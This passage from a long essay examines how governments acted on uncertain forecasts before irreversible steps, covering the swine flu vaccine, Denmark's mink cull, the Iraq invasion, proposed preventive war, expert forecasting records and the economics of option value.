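In 1976 the government could have ordered the eggs, made the vaccine and prepared the clinics before deciding whether to vaccinate anyone. Only the injections were irreversible. Vaccine made up $100 million of Sencer's budget, so a stockpile would have cost most of the money even if the virus never returned. But if the government had waited for a second outbreak before giving the injections, the vaccine would have stayed in storage and some 400 people would not have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. If the virus had returned, some people would have died while waiting for a shot. The government could have weighed the risk of those deaths using the roughly 2% to 20% chance that the virus would return.

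Denmark could also have treated its breeding mink as a separate decision, an option the announcement obscured. Farmers kill about four-fifths of their mink for fur every November. The remaining fifth, roughly 3 million animals, is the breeding stock, which mates in March and gives birth around the start of May. The government could have killed the infected herds, let other farmers kill their non-breeding animals as usual, and banned mating until further notice. It could then have tested the healthy breeding animals frequently and waited until about March to decide what to do with them. Sweden did something close to this.

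Waiting would have carried some risk, because the institute expected infections to continue among the breeding animals over the winter. If the chance of a dangerous variant depends on how many mink are alive and for how long, keeping 3 million animals for four months would have carried roughly a tenth of the risk of a normal year of farming. The true share could be higher, since the virus was already widespread that November. But killing healthy breeding stock immediately removed only this remaining risk, and it was the part of the order that farmers could not reverse.

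## Preventive war and the 2003 invasion of Iraq

The Danish government destroyed an industry because of what a virus might do the following year. A government that starts a preventive war also acts on a forecast, attacking another country because it expects that country to be more dangerous later. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, the government believes the enemy is about to attack. A preventive war starts a war that might never have happened, and its deaths cannot be undone if the forecast proves wrong. The reasoning behind preventive war now also appears in proposals to strike or sabotage AI projects.

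President George W. Bush's administration called its policy pre-emption. But when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq probably could not build a nuclear weapon before 2007 unless it obtained fissile material abroad.

### From having weapons to using them

In October 2002 the agencies gave their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the parts that the White House released in July 2003, including how confident the agencies were in some of their judgements. The last column of the table below gives the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion.

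| What the agencies judged | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | High | No stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, though some missiles exceeded the permitted range |
| Iraq is continuing its weapons programmes and expanding some of them | High | No credible sign of renewed chemical production, and no mobile biological weapons plants |
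| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991 |
| When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, and whether he would secretly attack the United States or share them with al-Qaeda | Low | He had none to use or share |

The case for war depended on the last row. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told Parliament on 18 March 2003 that the possibility of terrorists obtaining such weapons was a "real and present danger". But someone who was 90% sure that Iraq had the weapons, and gave a 10% chance that Saddam would use or share them if left alone, should have put the risk of his doing so at only 9%.

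The agencies also thought Saddam was holding back from terrorist attacks to avoid giving Washington a stronger reason for war. They expected him to strike the United States, or turn to al-Qaeda, mainly if he believed his regime was about to fall. An invasion would therefore create the situation in which they thought he was most likely to use the weapons.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation chaired by John Chilcot, the Joint Intelligence Committee also warned in February 2003 that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. The committee found no intelligence of current co-operation between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Eliza Manningham-Buller, who headed Britain's domestic security service in early 2003, later told the inquiry that the invasion had increased the threat, citing the number of plots and the plotters' own explanations of their motives.

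### The dissenters

Most US intelligence agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. It found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort, and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Air Force's intelligence director dissented separately, saying that Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for delivering biological or chemical agents.

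The Energy Department, whose experts knew most about centrifuges, also thought the tubes were unsuitable for them, but other purchases still led it to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from an inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, explains that this agreement was misleading because the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes, which the Energy Department had rejected as evidence. The phrase "most agencies" concealed the fact that the agencies had reached the same conclusion for incompatible reasons.

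### How the doubts disappeared

The WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements, but it did not think their original suspicion was foolish. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered that its nuclear programme was far larger than they had thought. Their mistake was that they became so sure of their suspicion that they required proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

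Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. Analysts called this a cover story, even though the tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was lying, so the explanation should not have made analysts more suspicious.

Analysts also built uncertain judgements on top of one another, which the commission calls "layering". They estimated that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, largely from gaps in its accounts and its capacity to make more. Satellite images of activity at ammunition depots led them to think Iraq had added much of this in the past year. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. The analysts did not know how much coverage had increased, and may have mistaken some of the increase in photographs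 for an increase in activity.

A senior analyst told the commission that chemical weapons specialists had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme. Then an informant code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons plants, a story he had invented. The specialists reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The written reports also understated the agencies' doubts. The agencies admitted only on page 13 of a 90-page classified document that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War. The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued" and omits the confidence ratings. The president's daily briefings had alarming headlines and often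 repeated claims from the same source, which made the claims look independently confirmed.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence. The October estimate does not appear to have started the move towards war. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the Bush administration turned against containing Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A senator requested the estimate only in September 2002, with a three-week deadline, shortly before Congress voted to authorize force. But earlier intelligence reports had contained most of the same errors, so the mistaken forecast may still have influenced the original decision.

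In Britain, neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor the officials making policy examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. Even Robin Cook, who resigned from the cabinet on 17 March, thought Iraq probably had some battlefield chemical munitions but nothing it could deliver against a city. He asked why war was suddenly necessary over a capability Iraq had possessed for twenty years. The inquiry cites his speech as proof that a minister could draw different conclusions from the same information.

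### The inspections that the invasion ended

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years without inspections (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). Hans Blix ran the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*, he suspected that Iraq still had banned weapons but wanted to keep looking.

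Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the UN's nuclear agency, reported on 7 March that inspectors had found no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear activities. He also linked the tubes to rockets (PBS, 2003). Iraq was destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range. The missiles' excessive range was almost the only important accusation that turned out to be true, and the inspectors were already dealing with it.

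Blix told the Security Council the same day that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take months, "not years, nor weeks", according to a United Nations account of the meeting. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March. Blix (2003) recalls in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that he presented the plan for their remaining work the next day, before the bombing began that night.

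A few more months of inspections could have greatly changed what governments believed. Suppose a minister was 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and thorough inspections had a 90% chance of finding them if they existed. If the inspectors then found nothing, the minister's confidence should have fallen to 47%.

The intelligence agencies' own forecast implied that delaying the invasion would do little harm, since they did not expect Iraq to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 and thought it had possessed chemical weapons for years without attacking the United States. Waiting had drawbacks, because keeping an army on Iraq's border was expensive and several governments argued that Iraq was co-operating only because the army was there. But France, Germany and Russia had proposed to continue both the inspections and the military pressure. The Iraq Inquiry found that Iraqi co-operation was imperfect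 but improving when the United States refused to allow more time.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group was able to establish whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because it could go almost anywhere and interview captured officials. But its findings came too late to affect the decision to invade.

### Saddam's intentions

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group in its later stages, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as Kerr reports in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. Saddam had nevertheless wanted others to believe he had more weapons than he did. Duelfer thought in retrospect that Saddam's decision to admit the inspectors was a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004).

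Supporters of the war could still point to Saddam's intentions. PBS's *Iraq Findings Conclude No Weapons of Mass Destruction Existed in Iraq* quotes the group's finding that he wanted to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended. Iraq was also evading the sanctions. The American agencies estimated that its illicit oil income rose from $580 million in 1998 to about $3 billion in 2002. In October 2004 Blair defended the invasion by citing Saddam's intentions, but he had given Parliament a different reason before the war.

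Those intentions might have justified a war later. But Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had estimated that Iraq would need at least five years after sanctions ended or became ineffective to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon. Governments would therefore probably have had time to respond. *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016) concluded that containment could have continued for some time and that in March 2003 there was "no imminent threat from Saddam Hussein".

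### The dead

Chilcot said the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009, "and probably many more", most of them civilians. MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016) reports 179 British and almost 4,500 American military deaths.

Household survey estimates of Iraqi deaths varied widely. The Iraq Family Health Survey, conducted by Iraqi ministries with the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006) estimated 655,000 excess deaths over almost the same period. Excess deaths are all deaths, including those from disease, beyond the number expected at pre-war death rates. But Burnham and colleagues attributed about 600,000 of theirs to violence, so the difference in definition does not explain the gap. The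 Iraq Family Health Survey interviewed about five times as many households, which makes its figure for violent deaths more credible.

Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, estimated about 460,000 excess deaths by mid-2011. They put the main part of that total at about 405,000, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000. The true number of Iraqi deaths is very probably in the hundreds of thousands.

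Withdrawing the troops could not restore the state they had overthrown. In 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, a decision the Iraq Inquiry considers an important cause of Sunni Arab alienation and the insurgency.

### A war that was urged but not fought

After 1945, some prominent people recommended threatening or attacking the Soviet Union while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

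In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He thought it would almost certainly give in, and that war would come sooner or later if it did not. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes this conditional threat from a call for an unprovoked attack. But Russell was willing to accept the consequences if the threat failed. In a letter of May 1948, he predicted that a war would devastate western Europe and wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He later denied having held such views, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

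The evidence about the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the atomic bomb, is weaker. He is often quoted as saying that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, but the quotation comes from an obituary that Clay Blair wrote for Life magazine in 1957. Von Neumann's own statements are consistent with it but do not go as far. In a 1951 letter, he predicted that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably lead to total war and called for the fastest possible rearmament.

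President Truman publicly ruled out preventive war in September 1950, after his navy secretary had spoken in favour of it. President Eisenhower's government adopted a written policy against it in 1954. *A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg, 1988) shows that officials had taken the idea more seriously in private than these statements suggest.

An attack probably would not have worked. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic bombing of 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombing would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could still have advanced into western Europe.

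### Snow's certainty

Unlike Russell, who gave no date for his forecast of war, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow set a time limit in a December 1960 lecture to American scientists, published as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He warned, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty if countries failed to agree on limits and more of them acquired bombs, and he used the forecast to argue for an arms agreement, not a war.

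Much of what Snow feared happened in the 1960s. The world's nuclear arsenals grew from about 20,000 weapons to about 38,000, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests above ground but did not stop the arms race. No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident, so Snow was wrong to call such an explosion a certainty, although the treaty may have reduced the risk somewhat.

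The risk may still have been significant. When an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, a single switch may have prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him.

The long peace between nuclear powers is weak evidence about the size of the risk of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one until now. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%, only about twice as high. The long peace is strong evidence against more extreme forecasts, however. If each decade had carried a 50% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for this long would have been about 1 in 200.

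The survival of both sides therefore cannot show that Russell and von Neumann exaggerated the danger. The better argument against a preventive attack is that it would have killed millions of people without reliably ending the threat, which the Harmon committee's figures supported in 1949.

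## What the cases share and what a list of failures hides

Nobody fought the preventive war that Bertrand Russell was willing to risk, so his forecast remains untested. Governments did carry out the seven policies in the table. Each depended on the same four claims, labelled "trend", "harm", "remedy" and "nothing milder". The table lists harm as a failed claim only where the trend continued but the harm did not follow. "Contrary evidence" means the first public finding or event that undermined one of the four claims.

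| Case | Forecast | Stated confidence | Claims that failed | From action to contrary evidence | From that evidence to a halt | What could be restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American eugenic laws, from 1907 | "Defectives" are outbreeding everyone else | Stated as fact | Trend, remedy, nothing milder | 6 years | About 60 years | Money for a few survivors |
| India's sterilizations, 1976 | Mass famine in the 1970s | Certain, whatever anyone did | Harm, remedy, nothing milder | Evidence came 8 years earlier | 9 years, though compulsion lasted less than one | Free choice for people not yet sterilized |
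| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | An epidemic in the autumn | 2% to 20% in private, "will be" in a minister's note | Trend, nothing milder | Evidence came 2 months before the first injection | 4 months | Nearly everything, except for those killed or left with nerve damage |
| China's one-child policy, 1980 | 4.3 billion people by 2080 | Exact figures, no probabilities | Trend, nothing milder | 5 years | 30 years | Permission to have children, but not the missing generation |
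| Life without parole for children, laws of 1992–95 | Tens of thousands more violent boys | Close to certain | Trend, remedy, nothing milder | 1 to 4 years | 16 years, for mandatory sentences | Freedom for nearly 1,300 people so far, but not their youth |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Iraq will use its banned weapons or share them | High that it had them, low on their use | Trend, remedy, nothing milder | Evidence came 2 weeks earlier | Almost 9 years, until American troops left | Neither the dead nor the old state |
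| Danish mink cull, 2020 | Mink variants will weaken the vaccines | "Significant risk" | Nothing milder was never properly tested; the main forecast is untested | 2 weeks, for one variant | None, because the killing finished first | The right to farm mink, but not the industry |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Chinese row uses 1985, when two researchers calculated that a two-child plan could meet the official population target. Someone who counted only the 2000 census would put 20 years in one column and 15 in the next.

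### Early evidence and late halts

Evidence against the forecast appeared within six years in every case, and in three cases it appeared before the irreversible step. For example, Indian farmers harvested a record wheat crop eight years before the Emergency sterilizations, and two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors reported finding no revived nuclear programme there.

Evidence that a forecast was wrong rarely ended the policy. American officials knew by August 1976 that swine flu was not spreading, but they stopped the injections in December because vaccinated people were becoming paralysed. Indian voters voted out a government that had abused them. The US Supreme Court struck down mandatory life sentences for juveniles mainly because adolescents are immature. Of the seven governments, only China's gave up its policy largely because the trend had differed from the forecast.

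The two policies that were halted fastest had harmed people with some power. Vaccinated Americans had doctors who reported their symptoms, and Indian villagers had votes. Asylum inmates, Chinese parents and teenage prisoners had little of either, and the policies that harmed them lasted for decades. Seven cases cannot prove that power made the difference, but that explanation fits them better than the strength of the evidence does.

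Confidence also tended to grow as a forecast passed from one person to the next. Van Wagenen admitted in 1912 that nobody could count the "defective classes" accurately, but by 1927 Justice Holmes was writing as if the country were about to be swamped. Advisers on swine flu privately gave odds, and within five days the forecast had become "there will be." The public version of the American intelligence agencies' report on Iraq left out the words "we judge."

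The forecasters were often right about the first step in their argument. India's population did grow, the United States did have about 33 million 10- to 17-year-olds in 2010, and the coronavirus was spreading among Danish mink. Most of their errors were about what people would do next, such as how farmers would farm or teenagers would behave.

### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert prediction in politics and economics. Over almost 20 years, he put questions to some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts rated three outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. This is probably why some accounts of the study report 28,000 predictions and others 82,361, about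 three times as many.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. A review of their later book, *Superforecasting*, reports that about 15% of the events the experts had given little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. If each of the four claims behind a drastic measure were only as reliable as those sure things, all four would be true about 28% of the time.

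Tetlock found that forecasters' accuracy depended more on their style of thinking than on their qualifications or access to secrets. He called the worse forecasters hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea to everything and often described events as certain or impossible. He called the better ones foxes. They drew on many kinds of information and often said "however". DiIulio's forecast, based on 6% of boys, and Song Jian's, based on a fixed birth rate, look like hedgehog forecasts. A politician who wants a clear answer will probably find a hedgehog more useful.

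People often make these results sound worse than they are. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so ignoring experts is no solution. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done well. Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) concedes a point to the economist John Cochrane, who thought hedgehogs might be better at conditional forecasts, which the study failed to capture. This gap matters because nearly every warning behind a drastic policy is conditional.

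The study also looked only a few years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) tested longer forecasts, using questions that Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also did this for changes to national borders.

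When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. They were not exaggerating the risk to make their subject seem important, as the researchers had suspected they might. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how often forecasters would rate a country that changed as more likely to do so than one that did not. Looking 25 years ahead, specialists would have done this about 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. But specialists in border disputes were no better than other forecasters at predicting border changes, and both groups tended to underestimate the chance of such changes.

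This evidence is encouraging but thin. Only three countries on the lists changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. They warn against relying too much on a good record when the event is rare. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters at 18%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but a single one would have reversed the ranking.

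### Population projections

Demographers have one of the best long-range forecasting records. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared United Nations projections of the world's population in 2000 with the figure demographers later accepted. The errors ranged from 1% to 7%, and a projection made in 1958 was 3.6% too high.

Projections for single countries were much worse. The average error was under 5% for projections five years ahead and 17% for those thirty years ahead, and a few were off by more than half. Many of these errors cancel out in the world total. For large regions, projections of the number of people between about 15 and 64 were usually within 2%. But in Europe and North America, 15-year projections had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over. Most of the adults in a 15-year projection are already alive when demographers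 make it, but the number of small children depends on decisions couples have not yet made.

Over a century, those decisions affect almost everyone in the projection. In 2019 the UN expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) notes that in 2022 the UN expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. By 2024 it had lowered its figure for 2100 to 10.2 billion, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*.

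Forecasts do best when most of what they describe already exists or when forecasters quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters are among the best calibrated of all professionals because they give explicit odds and learn the answer within days. DiIulio could count on the number of teenagers in 2005 because they had all been born, but he had no such basis for predicting how many would kill. When Song forecast China's population for 2080, almost none of the people in it had been born.

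Simple extrapolation beat Tetlock's experts by assuming that things would go on as before for a few years. It failed badly in China, where Song held fertility fixed for a century just after it had halved, and so ignored the trend instead of extending it.

### The missing successes

The seven cases were chosen because their forecasts failed or are seriously disputed, so they cannot show how often confident forecasts fail. If governments had taken drastic action on 100 forecasts and 90 had been right, the ten failures would still fill the table. Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011) makes the general point that anyone can find examples of failure, and that a fair test compares rates of success and failure. Successes are also harder to notice, because a prevented disaster has no victims to count.

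The best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the ozone layer and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs.

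Their evidence was far from complete. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that 30 years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no worldwide loss for at least another 20 years at existing emissions. British scientists had reported a seasonal "ozone hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but most researchers thought it was an anomaly because it did not fit the models. According to Dialogue Earth, a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report suggested the threat was smaller than previously thought, and some members of Congress used it to argue against controls.

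In March 1988, six months after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, an international panel confirmed that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible. The models had predicted too little damage. They had also missed a threshold over Antarctica, where chlorine tripled without any visible effect before the ozone collapsed. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models allowed.

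The negotiators had planned for such surprises. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires governments to reassess the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. The original text, published by the FCDO (1990), Britain's foreign ministry, also let them cancel the 50% cut if two-thirds of the countries voting agreed and those countries accounted for two-thirds of consumption. This was weaker than a stop point, because the cuts went ahead unless a large majority objected.

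The reviews led governments to tighten the rules. Governments adopted the first changes in June 1990, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and industrialized countries had to end nearly all use of the main CFCs by 1996. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The reviews continue, and NOAA lists 31 December 2026 as the delivery date for the next full assessment.

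Successful policies have also rested on incomplete science. The Montreal Protocol did, but it differed from the sterilization campaigns in three ways. Its supporters could point to a chemical mechanism that laboratories could test, and they started with half the cut that turned out to be necessary. If the supporters had been wrong, companies would have lost a great deal of money but could have gone back to making CFCs.

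Even this successful treaty came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. In that time, chlorine in the atmosphere rose from about two parts per billion to three, and the Antarctic ozone hole had appeared at roughly two. CFCs last for decades, and nobody could remove them once the evidence came in.

Delay in banning asbestos led to many deaths. By 1965 doctors had plausible but unproven evidence that it caused mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that usually appears decades after someone inhales the fibres. The Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. According to a Dutch estimate that the European Environment Agency published in 2001, the country would have 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030, and a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of them, or 65%. A mistaken ban would have made buildings more expensive, but the government could have lifted it after a few years.

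### If the forecasts had been true

Many people would say the accuracy of the forecasts is beside the point, because forced sterilization was wrong either way. In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander debates this through invented characters. One of them, Adraste, says American eugenics "wouldn't have been any better if it was scientifically competent" and wants a taboo on the whole subject. Her opponent, Beroe, replies that environmentalists supported far more forced sterilizations in India, yet nobody treats saving whales as a step towards repeating them. Beroe would condemn the coercion in both cases and keep the harmless ideas. She accepts that past atrocities should make people wary of similar actions, but would rarely extend this to speech or belief, because a society that bans arguments loses its ability to correct itself. Alexander agrees with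 her on this.

A third character, Coria, appears in the footnotes and claims that "in expectation, Paul Ehrlich did nothing wrong". She argues that Ehrlich had good reason to expect a catastrophe, since few forecasters foresaw the new crops that averted it, and that, given his forecast, only mass sterilization could have prevented it. She adds that governments may override rights in an emergency, as they do with quarantine, and that Ehrlich put his case to governments instead of acting alone. She concludes that he was unintelligent but not immoral. Alexander rejects her conclusion but admits that it bothers him, because he finds it hard to say where a government's power to override rights should end.

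Coria's defence fails even for someone who cares only about consequences. India was already growing the new wheat when Ehrlich's book appeared, and by Ehrlich's own account population control worked too slowly to prevent the famines he predicted for the 1970s. The policy also did not get the democratic hearing that Coria relies on. India's government adopted it while holding opponents in jail and censoring newspapers, and voters rejected it once they could consider it. An expected-value argument has to include the probability that the remedy will work and that nothing milder will, and Coria assumes both.

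Most people accept exceptions to rights in emergencies, and they rely on forecasts to judge whether there is an emergency. They therefore need to know how often such forecasts are wrong. Holmes compared Carrie Buck's sterilization to compulsory vaccination and said that the nation was in danger; he did not deny that she had rights. Bush and Blair likewise presented the invasion of Iraq as a defence against a threat.

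The lesson also applies to policies that a rule about consent would have allowed. Americans volunteered for the swine flu vaccine, so the government could respect their rights without keeping it in storage. Denmark's mink farmers had a good legal complaint, but a lawful cull with full compensation could have destroyed the same industry for the same doubtful reasons.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten combines the two lessons. If someone thinks the only way to save the world is to do what most people would call a serious human rights violation, the commenter suggests, their reasoning has probably gone wrong. Another commenter objects that eugenics was common-sense morality for many people in the 1930s, and prefers a firm rule requiring individual consent. The history of the sterilization laws supports the second commenter, since the people who passed them did not feel they were violating anyone's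 rights.

In some cases only such a rule would have helped. Better forecasting did not stop the American sterilizations, because many of their supporters had reasons that the 1917 calculation did not address. Sometimes the forecast is even correct. A state that sterilized couples who both carried the gene for phenylketonuria would be right about the genetics. A ban on sterilizing people without their consent would protect those couples, and it would have protected Carrie Buck in 1927 without requiring the judges to know any genetics.

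## How sure one must be before an irreversible step

A ban on sterilizing people without their consent protects them however accurate the forecasts are. For many other irreversible measures, such as closing an industry or starting a war, no such rule is enough, and a government has to decide how likely the predicted harm must be before it acts. Economists studying this question since the 1970s have found that a measure can be worth more than it costs and still be worth postponing, if the government will learn something useful in the meantime and the delay does not do too much damage.

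### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a town must decide whether to let a developer build in a wild valley. The developer can build next year as easily as this year, but nobody can restore the valley once it is built on. If the town will soon learn more about how much people value the valley, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of average gains and losses leaves out.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this benefit, now usually called option value. Claude Henry published the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. If the town builds in the first period, it is stuck with the buildings in the second, but if it preserves the valley, it can use new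 evidence to decide whether to build. Option value is the average gain from choosing after seeing the evidence instead of making the best single choice beforehand. Even someone who doesn't mind risk benefits from it. It is never negative, and it is zero if nothing the town could learn would change its decision.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will settle permanently at either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $2,200, so building now brings an expected profit of $600. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen has an expected profit of $773 in today's money. Following the rule "invest if benefits exceed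 costs" would therefore lower the firm's expected profit by $173. McDonald and Siegel had shown in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) that a firm facing ordinary uncertainty may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Waiting is useful only if it brings information. The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. A ministry gains nothing by putting off a decision for a year if no study is under way and no new evidence is likely.

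### A worked example

Suppose an irreversible measure costs 20 and would completely prevent a harm of 100, both in billions of dollars or any other shared unit. Let C be the cost, L the harm and p the probability of the harm.

If the government has no chance to learn more, acting costs C and doing nothing costs pL on average. It should act if p is greater than C/L, which is 20%.

Now suppose that after a year the government will know for certain whether the harm is coming. If it isn't, the government does nothing and pays nothing. If it is, the government takes the measure a year late. It pays C and suffers a delay loss of dL, where d is the share of the harm that it can no longer prevent. Waiting therefore costs p(C + dL) on average, so acting at once is better only if p is greater than C/(C + dL).

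| Delay loss (d) | Probability needed if the measure costs 5 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 5% | 20% | 50% |

In the middle column, the threshold stops falling once the delay loss reaches 0.8. At that level, a late measure would cost 20 and prevent only 20 of harm, so a government that waited would have no reason to take it.

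The delay loss, the share of the benefit lost by waiting, affects whether to act now as much as the probability does, yet people arguing for drastic measures rarely estimate it. Trying a two-child plan across China for five years would have given up about 2% of the reduction in population growth that Song Jian's forecast seemed to call for. With a delay loss of 0.02 and a policy that does a fifth as much damage as the forecast harm, the government should have been 91% sure before it imposed a one-child limit. The Dutch delay in banning asbestos lost about 65% of the lives that an early ban could have affected. With that delay loss and an equally damaging policy, the threshold is 24%, and doctors' suspicions in 1965 may well have been that strong.

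With a probability of 60% and a delay loss of 0.1, acting at once costs 20 and waiting costs 18 on average. Learning the truth saves 8 on average, because four times in ten the government avoids spending 20 unnecessarily. The delay costs 6 on average, because six times in ten the government loses 10 that it could have saved. Waiting is therefore better by 2. Economists have used "option value" for both the 8 and the 2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version measures the value of learning if one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of waiting.

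### Putting all four claims into the calculation

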